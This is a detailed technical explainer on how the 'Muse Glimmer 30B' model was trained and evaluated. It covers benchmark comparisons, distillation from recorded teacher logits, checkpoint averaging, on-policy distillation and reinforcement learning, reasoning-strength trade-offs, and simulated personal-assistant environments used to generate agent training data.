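The MMMU-Pro scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models. Yue, Zheng and colleagues made the test, described in *MMMU-Pro*, from an older one called MMMU by removing the questions that text-only models could answer and adding more answer options. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows why such questions are a problem. It tested another model, GLM-5.2, on MMMU with and without the images. The images raised the model's accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7%, but its art score was slightly higher without them (63.3%) than with them (56.7%).

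Even with the filter, MMMU-Pro requires a lot of subject knowledge, which comes from the text model, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the encoders. The four tests show no clear benefit from Muse Glimmer's large encoder. All three models score well below the best large models, which reach 89% in Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*.

More thinking helps Muse Glimmer with charts but barely helps it read. Raising the setting for how much the model thinks before answering from the lowest level to "high", the level used in Meta's table, increased its CharXiv score from 75.4 to 78.8. OmniDocBench rose by only half a point and ScreenSpot Pro by 0.3. One would expect this pattern if the encoder limits how well the model reads, but the scores don't prove it.

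### A test by outsiders

Roboflow, which makes computer-vision tools, has tested all three models on its own set of images. Its *Vision Evals* (2026) covers five tasks. Fixed formulas score object detection and text reading (OCR), while another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checks the answers for the other three tasks against the correct ones. The scores below are in percent. Gemma's come from Roboflow's *Gemma 4 31B vs Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and Qwen's from its *Qwen3.5-27B vs Qwen3.6 27B* (2026).

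| Task | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 66.2 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| Detecting objects | 41.0 | 47.5 | 59.7 |
| Identifying a specific thing | 81.3 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Reasoning about an image | 57.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Average of these four | 61.5 | 57.7 | 67.1 |

Roboflow has no OCR results for the two rivals, so the averages here leave that task out.

Qwen's overall lead is doubtful. Its 67.1 average came from a build with 8-bit weights, and the full-precision build averaged only 61.9, about the same as Muse Glimmer. Compression does not normally improve a model, so the difference between the builds is probably due to chance or to the way Roboflow ran them. Scores on individual tasks also vary a lot. Qwen's counting score, for example, ranged from 62.2 to 71.6 across three runs. Muse Glimmer's scores come from a single run per task (Roboflow, 2026).

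Its weakness in object detection looks real, however. In this task, the model must draw a box around every object of a given kind, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true one well enough. Gemma's three runs scored between 46.8 and 48.0, well above Muse Glimmer's 41.0, and Qwen scored higher still. The newer Qwen3.8 27B, released in the same month as Muse Glimmer, scored 65.7 in Roboflow's *Muse Glimmer 30B vs Qwen3.8 27B* (2026).

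The OCR results have the same pattern. Muse Glimmer scored 82.9% for transcribing text and 80.2% for putting it into a structured format, but only 54.4% for reading single values and 14.8% when it also had to mark where the text was. Its overall OCR score was 60.7%, compared with 92.1% in an earlier version of Roboflow's test, so the score depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Despite these results, an agent may still hit the buttons it tries to click, because a click only has to land somewhere inside the button, whereas a box needs all four edges in roughly the right place. But Muse Glimmer seems a poor choice for work that depends on exact positions, such as marking every defect in a photo or every name on a form.

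Roboflow's comparison uses a low thinking setting. At a high setting, Muse Glimmer's reasoning score rose from 57.6 to 62.9, while its OCR score stayed about the same at 60.1, much as in Meta's own tests.

Muse Glimmer averaged 61.4% across all five tasks and ranked 39th of 68 models. Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of its teacher, averaged 73.8% in Roboflow's *Gemma 4 31B vs Muse Spark 1.2*. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 89.4%. Qwen3.8 27B, which is about the same size as Muse Glimmer, is the stronger choice for images. It averaged 69.5% on the four tasks other than OCR, the best result of any open-weight model. Muse Glimmer beat it only at counting, by about a point.

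## Learning from Muse Spark's probabilities in pre-training

Muse Glimmer got most of its general knowledge in pre-training. Two shorter stages of mid-training followed, and then post-training, which turned the result into an agent. For most of pre-training, the student learned to match Muse Spark's probabilities for the next token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes these stages before post-training:

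| Stage | Data | What the student learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first 95% | Web pages, code, mathematics, multilingual text, images | Muse Spark's probabilities |
| Pre-training, last 5% | The same broad collection | The actual next token |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | Similar data plus synthetic reasoning | Not stated |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | Longer texts and agent sessions added | The actual next token |

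Meta filtered the pre-training data with fixed rules and quality classifiers, and removed duplicates and material that overlapped with its benchmarks.

### Why probabilities teach more than the text alone

Take "The capital of Australia is" again, this time with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The teacher and a half-trained student give these (invented) probabilities:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
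|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (t) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student (s) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL = Σ_i t_i ln(t_i / s_i)

In this example, the loss is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40), or about 0.105. The last two tokens add nothing because the student's probabilities for them already match the teacher's. The loss is zero only when all four probabilities match.

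Training lowers the loss by changing the student's logits. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token i is s_i − t_i. One step of training therefore raises Canberra's logit by an amount proportional to 0.20, lowers Sydney's by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged.

Ordinary pre-training uses the cross-entropy loss, −ln s_y, where s_y is the student's probability for y, the token that came next. If the page continues with Canberra, the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The training step then raises Canberra's logit in proportion to 0.60 and lowers those of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in proportion to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. It lowers Melbourne's and Perth's even though the student's probabilities for them were already right. If the next page is about a common mistake and continues with Sydney, the step raises Sydney's logit.

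Over many pages these errors cancel out. If the four words followed this opening as often as the teacher predicts, the average step would be the same with either loss. The teacher's probabilities give the student that average from a single occurrence. Without them, the student would need around 100 occurrences of the same opening to estimate a 60% probability to within about 5 percentage points, and most long passages occur only once. The real advantage is smaller than this suggests, because a model also learns from similar passages. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, which real text would correct.

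### Recording the scores while the teacher was learning

Meta recorded the 256 highest logits of the teacher model, Muse Spark, at each position while Muse Spark was still being pre-trained. Meta calls this method co-distillation.

This saves a lot of computation, because a model in training has to compute its logits anyway and recording them takes little more than storage. Running a finished teacher over the same text again takes about 2 operations per token for each active parameter, while training the student takes about 6. Meta says the open-weight version of Muse Spark has 42 billion active parameters. A separate run with a teacher of that size would have added about half as much computation as the student's whole pre-training.

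The drawback is that a model predicts badly early in its own training, so the real next token may have been a better target than the earliest recorded probabilities. Meta does not say whether it used the records in their original order or left out the early ones.

Matching probabilities token by token also requires both models to split text the same way. Muse Glimmer uses Llama 4's tokenizer, so Muse Spark probably uses it too.

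Storage is the obvious reason for keeping only 256 scores. Each score takes two bytes, plus three to identify its token, so 256 scores take 1,280 bytes per position. All 202,048 scores, at two bytes each, would take about 404,000 bytes. For 15 trillion tokens, the likely scale of the training run, keeping 256 scores per position would take about 19 petabytes, and keeping all of them would take about 6,000 petabytes.

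### What the student loses with the other scores

Suppose Meta had kept only the top two scores in the four-token example. Canberra and Sydney together hold 0.80 of the teacher's probability. The student's probabilities still have to add up to one, but putting any on Melbourne or Perth no longer lowers the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives Canberra 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, Sydney 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the others zero.

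Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues proved this in general in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025). If the kept tokens hold a share M of the teacher's probability, the student learns t_i / M for each of them and pushes the rest towards zero. This makes the student overconfident, and even one that already matched the teacher would drift away from it.

With 256 tokens, the effect is usually much smaller than in the example. If those tokens hold 99% of the probability, a token that should get 60% gets 60.6%. But they hold less where many continuations are possible, such as at the start of a surname. If the real next token is a rare name outside the teacher's top 256, the student learns to treat it as nearly impossible.

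Losing unlikely tokens matters more during further training than when the model generates text. Further training has to recover any useful token that the student has learned to rule out, while for generation Meta recommends sampling from only the 64 most likely tokens.

Anshumann and colleagues examined several remedies. One spreads the missing probability evenly over the missing tokens, and another gives it all to the token that actually came next. A third adds a "ghost token" that stands for all the missing tokens together, so the student learns their total probability but not how it is divided among them. Their preferred method instead stores tokens drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so that unlikely tokens are sometimes included and the stored probabilities are correct on average.

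The table below shows the probabilities that the student learns from each method in the example. For methods that depend on chance or on the real text, it gives the average, assuming that the text follows the teacher's probabilities.

| Method | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Top two only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest spread evenly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
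| Rest to the actual next token | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Ghost token | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 in total | (shared with Melbourne) |
| Random sampling | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Spreading the remaining probability evenly looks good here only because just two tokens are missing. With Muse Glimmer's vocabulary, it would give equal probability to more than 200,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense in any given sentence.

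Meta does not say what it did with the missing probability during the first 95% of pre-training. It may have had little choice, because the first three remedies all require the total probability of the missing tokens, which can be calculated only from the full set of logits. If Meta recorded only the 256 raw logits, it lost that total, and applying the softmax to those 256 logits produces the inflated probabilities that Anshumann and colleagues warn about.

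### How the last 5% is meant to correct this

For the last 5% of pre-training, Meta stopped using the teacher's probabilities and trained with cross-entropy on the real text. Meta says it did this because keeping only the teacher's top scores introduces bias, and it cites Anshumann and colleagues. Llama 4's developers instead mixed the distillation and cross-entropy losses throughout training.

The example shows why the switch should help. The biased student gives Canberra 0.75, Sydney 0.25 and the others almost nothing. If the real text follows the original probabilities, the average training step lowers Canberra in proportion to 0.15 and Sydney in proportion to 0.05, and raises Melbourne and Perth in the same respective proportions, which reverses the push that created the bias. The correction is also strongest where the student is most wrong, because −ln s_y becomes very large when the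 student gives the real next token a probability near zero.

The last 5% of training can't recover Muse Spark's probabilities for tokens outside its top 256, because the student learns about unlikely tokens from the text, one outcome at a time. Real text also brings back the noise that distillation had removed. Meta does not report how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy before and after the switch, so outsiders can't tell how large the bias was or how much of it remained.

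The last five percent of pre-training still covers a lot of text, about 750 billion tokens if the full run covered 15 trillion.

### Averaging four late checkpoints

During the last 5%, Meta saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 200 steps. It did not use the final checkpoint by itself as the result of pre-training. It averaged the last one with three earlier ones, spaced 600 steps apart:

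w = (w_T + w_(T−600) + w_(T−1,200) + w_(T−1,800)) / 4

Here w_T is the full set of weights at the last step, and each weight is averaged separately. The result is a single model of the usual size, so the averaging adds no compute or memory use when the model runs.

Averaging the weights of the four checkpoints can help because each training step uses a limited batch of text, which makes the weights fluctuate around a good solution. Averaging cancels part of this fluctuation. If the checkpoints had independent errors, averaging would halve the typical error, but checkpoints from the same stretch of training share many of their errors, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging works only when the checkpoints' weights are already close together. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models would usually produce a useless network.

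Meta varied the number of checkpoints in the average and the spacing between them, and also tried giving recent checkpoints more weight. The weighted averages were slightly more stable, but their best results were similar to those of the plain average, which Meta chose. Meta says that a spacing of 200 steps consistently worked better than wider spacings, but the final recipe uses 600 steps, and Meta does not explain why.

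The averaged model did better (had lower perplexity) than the last checkpoint on all of Meta's perplexity tests. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The gains were larger on some sets, such as machine-learning papers and multilingual documents. Meta doesn't publish figures for these gains or any test of whether averaging made the model a better agent.

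### Mid-training: reasoning first, then long agent sessions

Mid-training started from the averaged model. Its first phase used data similar to that of pre-training, plus specialized and synthetic data, including written-out reasoning and structured solutions to problems. Post-training rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works better if the model already succeeds some of the time.

A model trained on a new kind of text can get worse at the old kind. To limit this, Meta used a learning rate below the peak rate in pre-training, so each step changed the weights less. It chose the rate to balance progress on the synthetic data against a loss on ordinary text that it considered acceptable. Meta does not say how large that loss was, or whether the student still learned from Muse Spark's probabilities in this phase.

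The second phase extended the context length from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens and added examples of tool use and whole agent sessions, some of them generated for this training. Agent sessions need the longer context because one with many tool calls quickly exceeds 32,768 tokens. The learning rate was again below the earlier peak.

In this phase Meta used only cross-entropy. It explains that long inputs and agent data differ so much from the earlier data that they make "teacher logits less reliable at this stage". This makes sense if the logits would have come from a version of Muse Spark similar to the one Meta recorded, before it had learned to work as an agent, because that version would predict the next token of a tool call poorly. The explanation makes less sense for the finished Muse Spark, and Meta does use the teacher's probabilities again in post-training, on text the student generates.

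The student may still have learned from Muse Spark after Meta dropped the logits. If Muse Spark wrote some of the synthetic text, cross-entropy on that text also teaches the student Muse Spark's probabilities, but through single samples. Meta says that Muse Spark produced some of the post-training examples, but does not name the model that wrote the mid-training text.

### How large the training run was

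Meta does not disclose how many tokens Muse Glimmer trained on or how much computation it used. Two published details allow estimates.

Meta saved 84 checkpoints, 200 steps apart, in the last 5% of pre-training, so that part had about 16,800 steps and all of pre-training about 336,000. The estimate for the total is fairly safe as long as Meta measured the 5% in steps or kept the amount of text per step constant.

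The second estimate uses the dense test models' ratio of 550 tokens per parameter, which gives about 15 trillion tokens. The total would be 14 trillion if Meta didn't count the weights that convert tokens to numbers and back, and 16 trillion if it counted the image encoder. This estimate is weaker, because Meta gives the ratio only for the experiments and could have used a different one for the final model. Together, the two estimates imply about 45 million tokens per step, which is high but not implausible for a run of this size.

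The teacher's size is uncertain as well. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reported that Meta did not disclose the original Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods when it released the model in April 2026. The open-weight version is about 28 times as large as Muse Glimmer, but is based on the later Muse Spark 1.2. PyTorch notes that it shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, but does not mention the April original.

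Meta does not say which version of Muse Spark it used to train Muse Glimmer. The dates suggest the original or its base model, because Muse Glimmer's training data end in January 2026 and Muse Spark 1.2 came out in August, the same month as Muse Glimmer. If the original was about as large as the open-weight version, Muse Glimmer was trained to imitate a model that could store far more facts but used only about one and a half times as many weights for each token.

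### How much the teacher contributed

*Muse Glimmer 30B* lists among its main contributions a demonstration that distillation from a much larger teacher can produce a capable small model. Meta did use distillation, and the finished model is capable. But Meta has not published a comparison with the same network trained on the same text without Muse Spark, so nobody outside the company knows how much the teacher contributed.

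Anshumann and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary cross-entropy, but their largest student had 3 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of Muse Glimmer's text model. The benefit may also be smaller in a long training run. If the teacher helps mainly by removing noise, it should help most when text is scarce, because a student trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter can average out more of the noise by itself. A strong teacher may still help the student learn patterns that it would not find alone, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

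Meta could have roughly estimated the teacher's effect by training two series of small dense models of increasing size, one with the teacher and one without. Without that comparison, Muse Glimmer's lead over its rivals in some agent tests could just as well come from its data, its long training or its post-training.

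## Post-training: correcting the student's own attempts and setting how long it thinks

After mid-training, Muse Glimmer could continue a text or an agent session, but it was not yet an assistant that reliably follows instructions. Post-training turned it into one in three stages, which *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists in this order:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to predict finished examples of good answers and agent sessions.
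2. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and Muse Spark supplies its probabilities for the next token at each step of them.
3. In reinforcement learning, the student again writes its own attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high scores more likely.

Meta does not publish how many examples or how much computation each stage used.

### Learning from finished examples

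The examples for supervised fine-tuning cover reasoning, programming, mathematics, tool use and general instructions. People wrote some of them and models generated others. In a sample Meta published, only the assistant's messages count towards the loss, so the student learns to write replies and tool calls but not to imitate the user.

Meta went through each dataset only about once, to preserve the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities:

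H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Repeating the same examples many times pushes a model towards a single memorized continuation, which lowers its entropy. A model that gives two continuations 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. This loss of variety would hurt the later reinforcement learning, which relies on differences between attempts at the same task.

### Transcripts from Muse Spark's own training

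Meta had many transcripts of Muse Spark's attempts at tasks, each with a reward, from the model's earlier reinforcement learning. It collected transcripts from several reinforcement learning runs, mainly for reasoning, tool use and agent work. It drew them from a range of checkpoints in each run, giving priority to later ones, when Muse Spark was more capable, and kept those whose reward was above a threshold. A task could appear more than once if the attempts came from different checkpoints or took different approaches, so the student could learn several ways to solve it.

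Like the logits that Meta recorded for pre-training, these transcripts were a by-product of training the teacher. The threshold removes low-scoring attempts, but it can let flawed ones through, because a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can still earn a high reward. It probably also favours tasks that were easy for Muse Spark, because more of its attempts at them succeeded. Meta does not disclose the threshold or the number of transcripts that passed it.

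Meta then converted the transcripts to a common format that keeps the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the final answer. It deleted rewards, graders' comments, stray copies of the prompt, and traces of tool interfaces that the student does not support. It rejected transcripts with malformed tool calls or message sequences.

Meta also excluded transcripts that revealed which model had written them. A student trained on transcripts where the assistant calls itself Muse Spark could learn to do the same.

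### Why copying is not enough

Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24. In the transcripts, Muse Spark writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. The student mistakenly writes 17 × 4 = 58. In its training examples, the sum always followed correct steps, so it hasn't learned what to write after this mistake. It adds 340 and 58 and answers 398.

*KDRL* (2025), a paper on combining distillation with reinforcement learning, uses the term exposure bias for this mismatch between the text a student trains on and the text it writes. The problem is especially severe in reasoning models because even a small error rate adds up over their long answers, as it does over an agent's many steps.

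The transcripts probably contain some mistakes that Muse Spark then corrected, and the student can learn from these. But Muse Spark is a much stronger model, so the student will often go wrong in other places.

### How the teacher corrects an attempt

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that the student generates, including its mistakes. Muse Spark processes the same text and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, without having to generate an answer itself.

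The table shows what this feedback could look like in the multiplication example, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Student's probability (s) | Teacher's probability (t) | Feedback, ln(t/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "58" after "17 × 4 =" | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.9 |
| "So" after the mistake | 0.85 | 0.25 | −1.2 |
| "Wait" after the mistake | 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.9 |

Negative feedback lowers the probability of a token and positive feedback raises it. The student becomes less likely to write 58. If it does write 58, it is more likely to stop and check, which it could not learn from the finished transcripts.

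If the feedback is averaged over the student's own probabilities and its sign reversed, the result is a loss known as the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ_i s_i ln(s_i / t_i)

The pre-training loss weighted each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. The choice matters because a small student cannot fully match its teacher. *MiniLLM* (2023), an early on-policy distillation paper, found that the teacher-weighted loss makes students overestimate continuations to which the teacher assigns low probability, so it used a loss weighted by the student's probability. Meta cites the paper but does not say which loss it used in post-training.

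On-policy distillation is slow because the student has to write long attempts during training, and Muse Spark has to process each of them. Recorded logits can't be used here because they were computed for other texts. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) sped up the process by running the student's writing, the teacher's scoring and the weight updates at the same time, but this means some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the student.

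They tested this on students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found that training ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast, with similar accuracy in competition mathematics. In the fastest case, a 4-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 tokens per second, up from 4,500, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.9% to 54.7%. The reverse KL loss did better than the teacher-weighted loss when the attempts were fresh, but lost more accuracy as the attempts became outdated.

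Meta cites this paper and one other as evidence that training on student-written text with teacher feedback is more sample-efficient than supervised fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues' experiments compare different ways of doing on-policy distillation and do not test that claim.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher. The student makes several attempts at each task, and a program or another model scores them. In GRPO, a common method that the Qwen team used for its Qwen3 models, training compares each attempt's score r_k with the average score for the same task:

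A_k = (r_k − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes every token of attempt k more likely if A_k is positive and less likely if A_k is negative. Meta does not name its method, but it also samples several attempts per prompt. The scores come from programs that check answers, signals that an agent has completed its task, and reward models, including some for human preferences. Meta also uses rewards for safety and privacy.

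A single score gives little information about where an attempt went wrong. In the multiplication example, a low score for the wrong answer would make all the tokens less likely, including the correct step 17 × 20 = 340, whereas the teacher's feedback singles out the 58. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as providing a fixed amount of information per attempt, and distillation as providing an amount that grows with the attempt's length. Reinforcement learning can, however, make the student better than its teacher, because the score does not depend on what Muse Spark would have written.

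Training for many goals at once can also make a model worse at some tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The model's score rose from 70.4 to 85.5 on an internal tool-use test but fell from 67.2 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The Qwen team accepted the drop to make the model more versatile. Meta also trained for many goals, but it does not publish scores from before and after each stage, so outsiders cannot check whether Muse Glimmer got worse at anything.

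### Does distillation help the later training?

Meta found that on-policy distillation "consistently improves downstream RL outcomes" compared with going straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. It also found that its recipe worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size. *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives no figures for either finding.

Distillation should provide some benefit because it can raise the student's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work on tasks that were previously too hard. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are the same and the student learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per task, a student that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success, while a student that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance.

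Qwen3 provides the most useful published comparison. The Qwen team took a student with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from teachers' finished answers. It then trained the student further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming tasks:

| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
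| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all four tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure presumably excludes training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Distillation takes little compute for a company that already has a strong teacher, as Meta did.

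The Qwen team also concluded that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expands the range of problems a student can solve. It measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. With distillation, this share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so each increase is just one more problem solved, which is very weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

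The Qwen3 experiment compares the two methods as alternatives, whereas Meta used one after the other. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later family of models that also read images, describes training in the same order as Meta's, first on teacher outputs, then with on-policy distillation, and then with reinforcement learning. This makes Meta's finding more plausible, but none of these results show how much the method helps an agent of Muse Glimmer's size.

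### Training one model to think for different lengths

Muse Glimmer writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning strength setting controls how much reasoning it writes and has four levels: low, medium, high and xhigh. One line in the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a session) selects the level.

Meta trained this ability during reinforcement learning. It divided the attempts at a prompt into groups with different reasoning strengths and gave each group its own penalty for length. Meta does not publish the formula, but a simple version shows how such a penalty works:

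score = correctness − λ × (tokens / 1,000)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the student solves a problem 30% of the time with 500 tokens of thinking and 60% of the time with 4,000. The average scores are:

| Penalty | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Large (λ = 0.1), for low strength | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Small (λ = 0.01), for high strength | 0.295 | 0.56 |

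Short thinking scores higher under the large penalty, even though it is right only half as often, while long thinking scores clearly higher under the small one. Because the prompt includes the penalty's strength, the student can learn both behaviours and choose between them.

Meta found that training for short thinking did not make the model worse at long thinking. The mixture also helped control the length of the reasoning at the higher strengths. But it left fewer high-strength attempts in each training step, and Meta says these attempts are the main source of new abilities, which then spread to the lower strengths.

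As a compromise, Meta sent some prompts only to the two higher strengths, high and xhigh, and the rest to all four. It does not disclose what proportion of prompts went only to the higher two. If Meta divided all attempts evenly among the four strengths, half would be at high or xhigh. Sending half of the prompts only to those two would raise that share to 75%.

### What more thinking buys

Meta tested Muse Glimmer at all four levels. These are some of the results, in percent:

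| Test | Low | Medium | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.7 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 36.2 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 34.6 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 58.7 | 66.6 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 68.4 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| MCPAtlas (answering questions with tools) | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
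| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

Thinking helps most with mathematics, competitive programming and puzzles, where scores rise by 25 to 33 points between the lowest thinking level and the best one. The medium level provides about two thirds to three quarters of that gain.

The benefit of going from high to xhigh is much less certain. Meta ran the 30 AIME questions ten times, so the drop there is 5 of 300 answers and could easily be chance. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the score fell from 43.6 to 39.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it rose from 51.7 to 54.3, but the test has only 89 tasks, so the gain is about two tasks. Meta recommends xhigh for the hardest long tasks, when quality matters more than speed.

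Meta also measured the cost of thinking on MMLU-ProX, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions in 29 languages. The token counts include the reasoning:

| Reasoning strength | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Points gained per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 557 | 76.9 | |
| Medium | 1,180 | 79.3 | 3.9 |
| High | 2,453 | 80.1 | 0.6 |
| xhigh | 3,397 | 80.0 | −0.1 |

The model scores about three points higher at xhigh than at low, but it writes six times as many tokens, so the user waits longer for the answer. For questions like these, medium seems the best choice, although the default is high.

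### What this says about multi-step reasoning

Meta presents multi-step reasoning as one of Muse Glimmer's main strengths. The results support this for problems that the prompt states in full. On these problems, the model does much better when it has room to write out the many steps it needs to reach the answer.

The evidence is weaker for agent work, where the steps include actions. The two software engineering tests require an agent to read files, edit code and check the result, yet their scores barely change with reasoning strength. On SWE-Bench Verified, scores vary by only 1.4 points, or about 7 of 500 tasks. A ceiling is unlikely to explain this, because SWE-Bench Pro scores are just as flat at only about 51%.

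One possible reason is that a coding agent gets much of its information from files and error messages, which more thinking cannot replace. Abilities learned at high strength may also have spread to low strength, as Meta describes. At low strength, the agent might also make up for shorter thinking by taking more steps, but outsiders cannot check this because Meta does not report the number of steps or tokens per task.

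Longer thinking does help on other agent tests. Computer use improves by 11 points from low to xhigh and web research by about 7, though these gains are much smaller than those in mathematics and puzzles. Muse Glimmer can clearly carry out multi-step tasks, but its success as an agent seems to depend less on long reasoning than Meta's description suggests. Someone who uses it mainly to fix code could start with low strength and lose little accuracy.

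### Thinking cannot be switched off

Muse Glimmer thinks before every answer, even at low strength. Meta warns on its model card that the usual llama.cpp options for turning reasoning off have no effect, because the template that formats each conversation always opens a section for thinking. Users can only choose a strength level or cap the number of thinking tokens.

Qwen3 has a mode without thinking, which is useful for simple requests but much less accurate on hard ones. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.4 on AIME 2024 with thinking and 31.0 without. Qwen3 also supports a limit on thinking. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to answer with what it has worked out so far. The Qwen team says the model can do this without specific training because it learned both modes. Muse Glimmer has no mode without thinking, so a strict token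 limit may work less well for it than choosing low strength, the setting Meta trained it to use for short reasoning.

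## How it was taught to use tools and recover from errors

A personal assistant works in someone's mailbox, calendar and files. Real sessions of this kind are hard to collect in large numbers, so Meta generated artificial ones, as *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes. Meta used them in the second phase of mid-training and again in supervised fine-tuning.

### Building a world for the agent

Each session takes place in a "universe", the digital life of one invented person. It has 10 to 14 contacts and several weeks of emails, chat messages, calendar entries and documents. Meta builds it in five steps:

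1. **Persona.** The software draws an age, a region and five personality scores at random. A language model turns these into a person with a name, a job, hobbies, habits and worries.
2. **Contacts.** Meta generates personas in batches and links them in a graph of relationships, which determines who writes to whom.
3. **Applications.** The software picks a realistic set of applications for this person and fills them in order. Contacts come first, so that later emails and meetings can refer to them.
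4. **Goals.** A model gets a short summary of the universe and proposes things the person might want done. It may use only the tools and contacts that exist there.
5. **Tasks.** Each goal becomes a request in everyday language. The software adds any missing material, such as an email thread, and writes rules for checking the result.

The random draws in the first step add variety that a model would not produce by itself. Ages are concentrated between 25 and 35, with a minimum of 18. Each personality score comes from a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, limited to values from 1 to 10. For some personas, Meta instead gives the model a passage of existing text and asks what kind of person could have written it.

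The imitation applications accept the same arguments as the real ones and return results in the same format. If the agent asks for the critical issues in a code repository, it gets a list invented for this universe. If it sends a WhatsApp message, a language model writes the contact's reply. The agent can also use the real web, and the clock can jump forward so a task can span several simulated days.

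This design comes from Agents Research Environments, which Froger and colleagues published in 2025. The same group, some of whom also worked on Muse Glimmer, built GAIA2, one of the agent tests Meta reports. GAIA2 also takes place in simulated universes of everyday applications, and its task types include execution, search, adaptability and time, which are nearly the same as the categories Meta lists for its training tasks. Meta screened its benchmarks for contamination, so the student should not have been trained on the test tasks themselves. But it was trained on very similar ones, so a good GAIA2 score is weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar work.

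### One task, from persona to training example

In an invented example that follows Meta's procedure, the persona is a 29-year-old physiotherapist in Leeds who has a meeting with a colleague, Tom, on Thursday. The model proposes rescheduling the meeting as a goal, which becomes the request "I can't make Thursday, can you find another time with Tom?" Nothing in the mailbox shows when Tom is free, so the software adds an email in which Tom offers Friday afternoon. The checking rules require that the Thursday entry is gone, that a new one is in a free slot on Friday afternoon, and that Tom has received the new time.

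An agent then attempts the task. Muse Spark played this part in the sessions about privacy and safety, but Meta does not name the model it used for the others. The run could go like this:

| Event | Does the student learn to produce it? |
|---|---|
| The person makes the request | No, only the agent's messages count |
| The agent searches its saved notes with a useless query | No, Meta excludes bad searches |
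| The agent finds Tom's email and chooses 15:00 on Friday | Yes |
| It calls the calendar tool with "Friday 3pm" as the date | No, Meta excludes bad calls |
| The tool returns an error that gives the correct date format | No, this is the tool's output |
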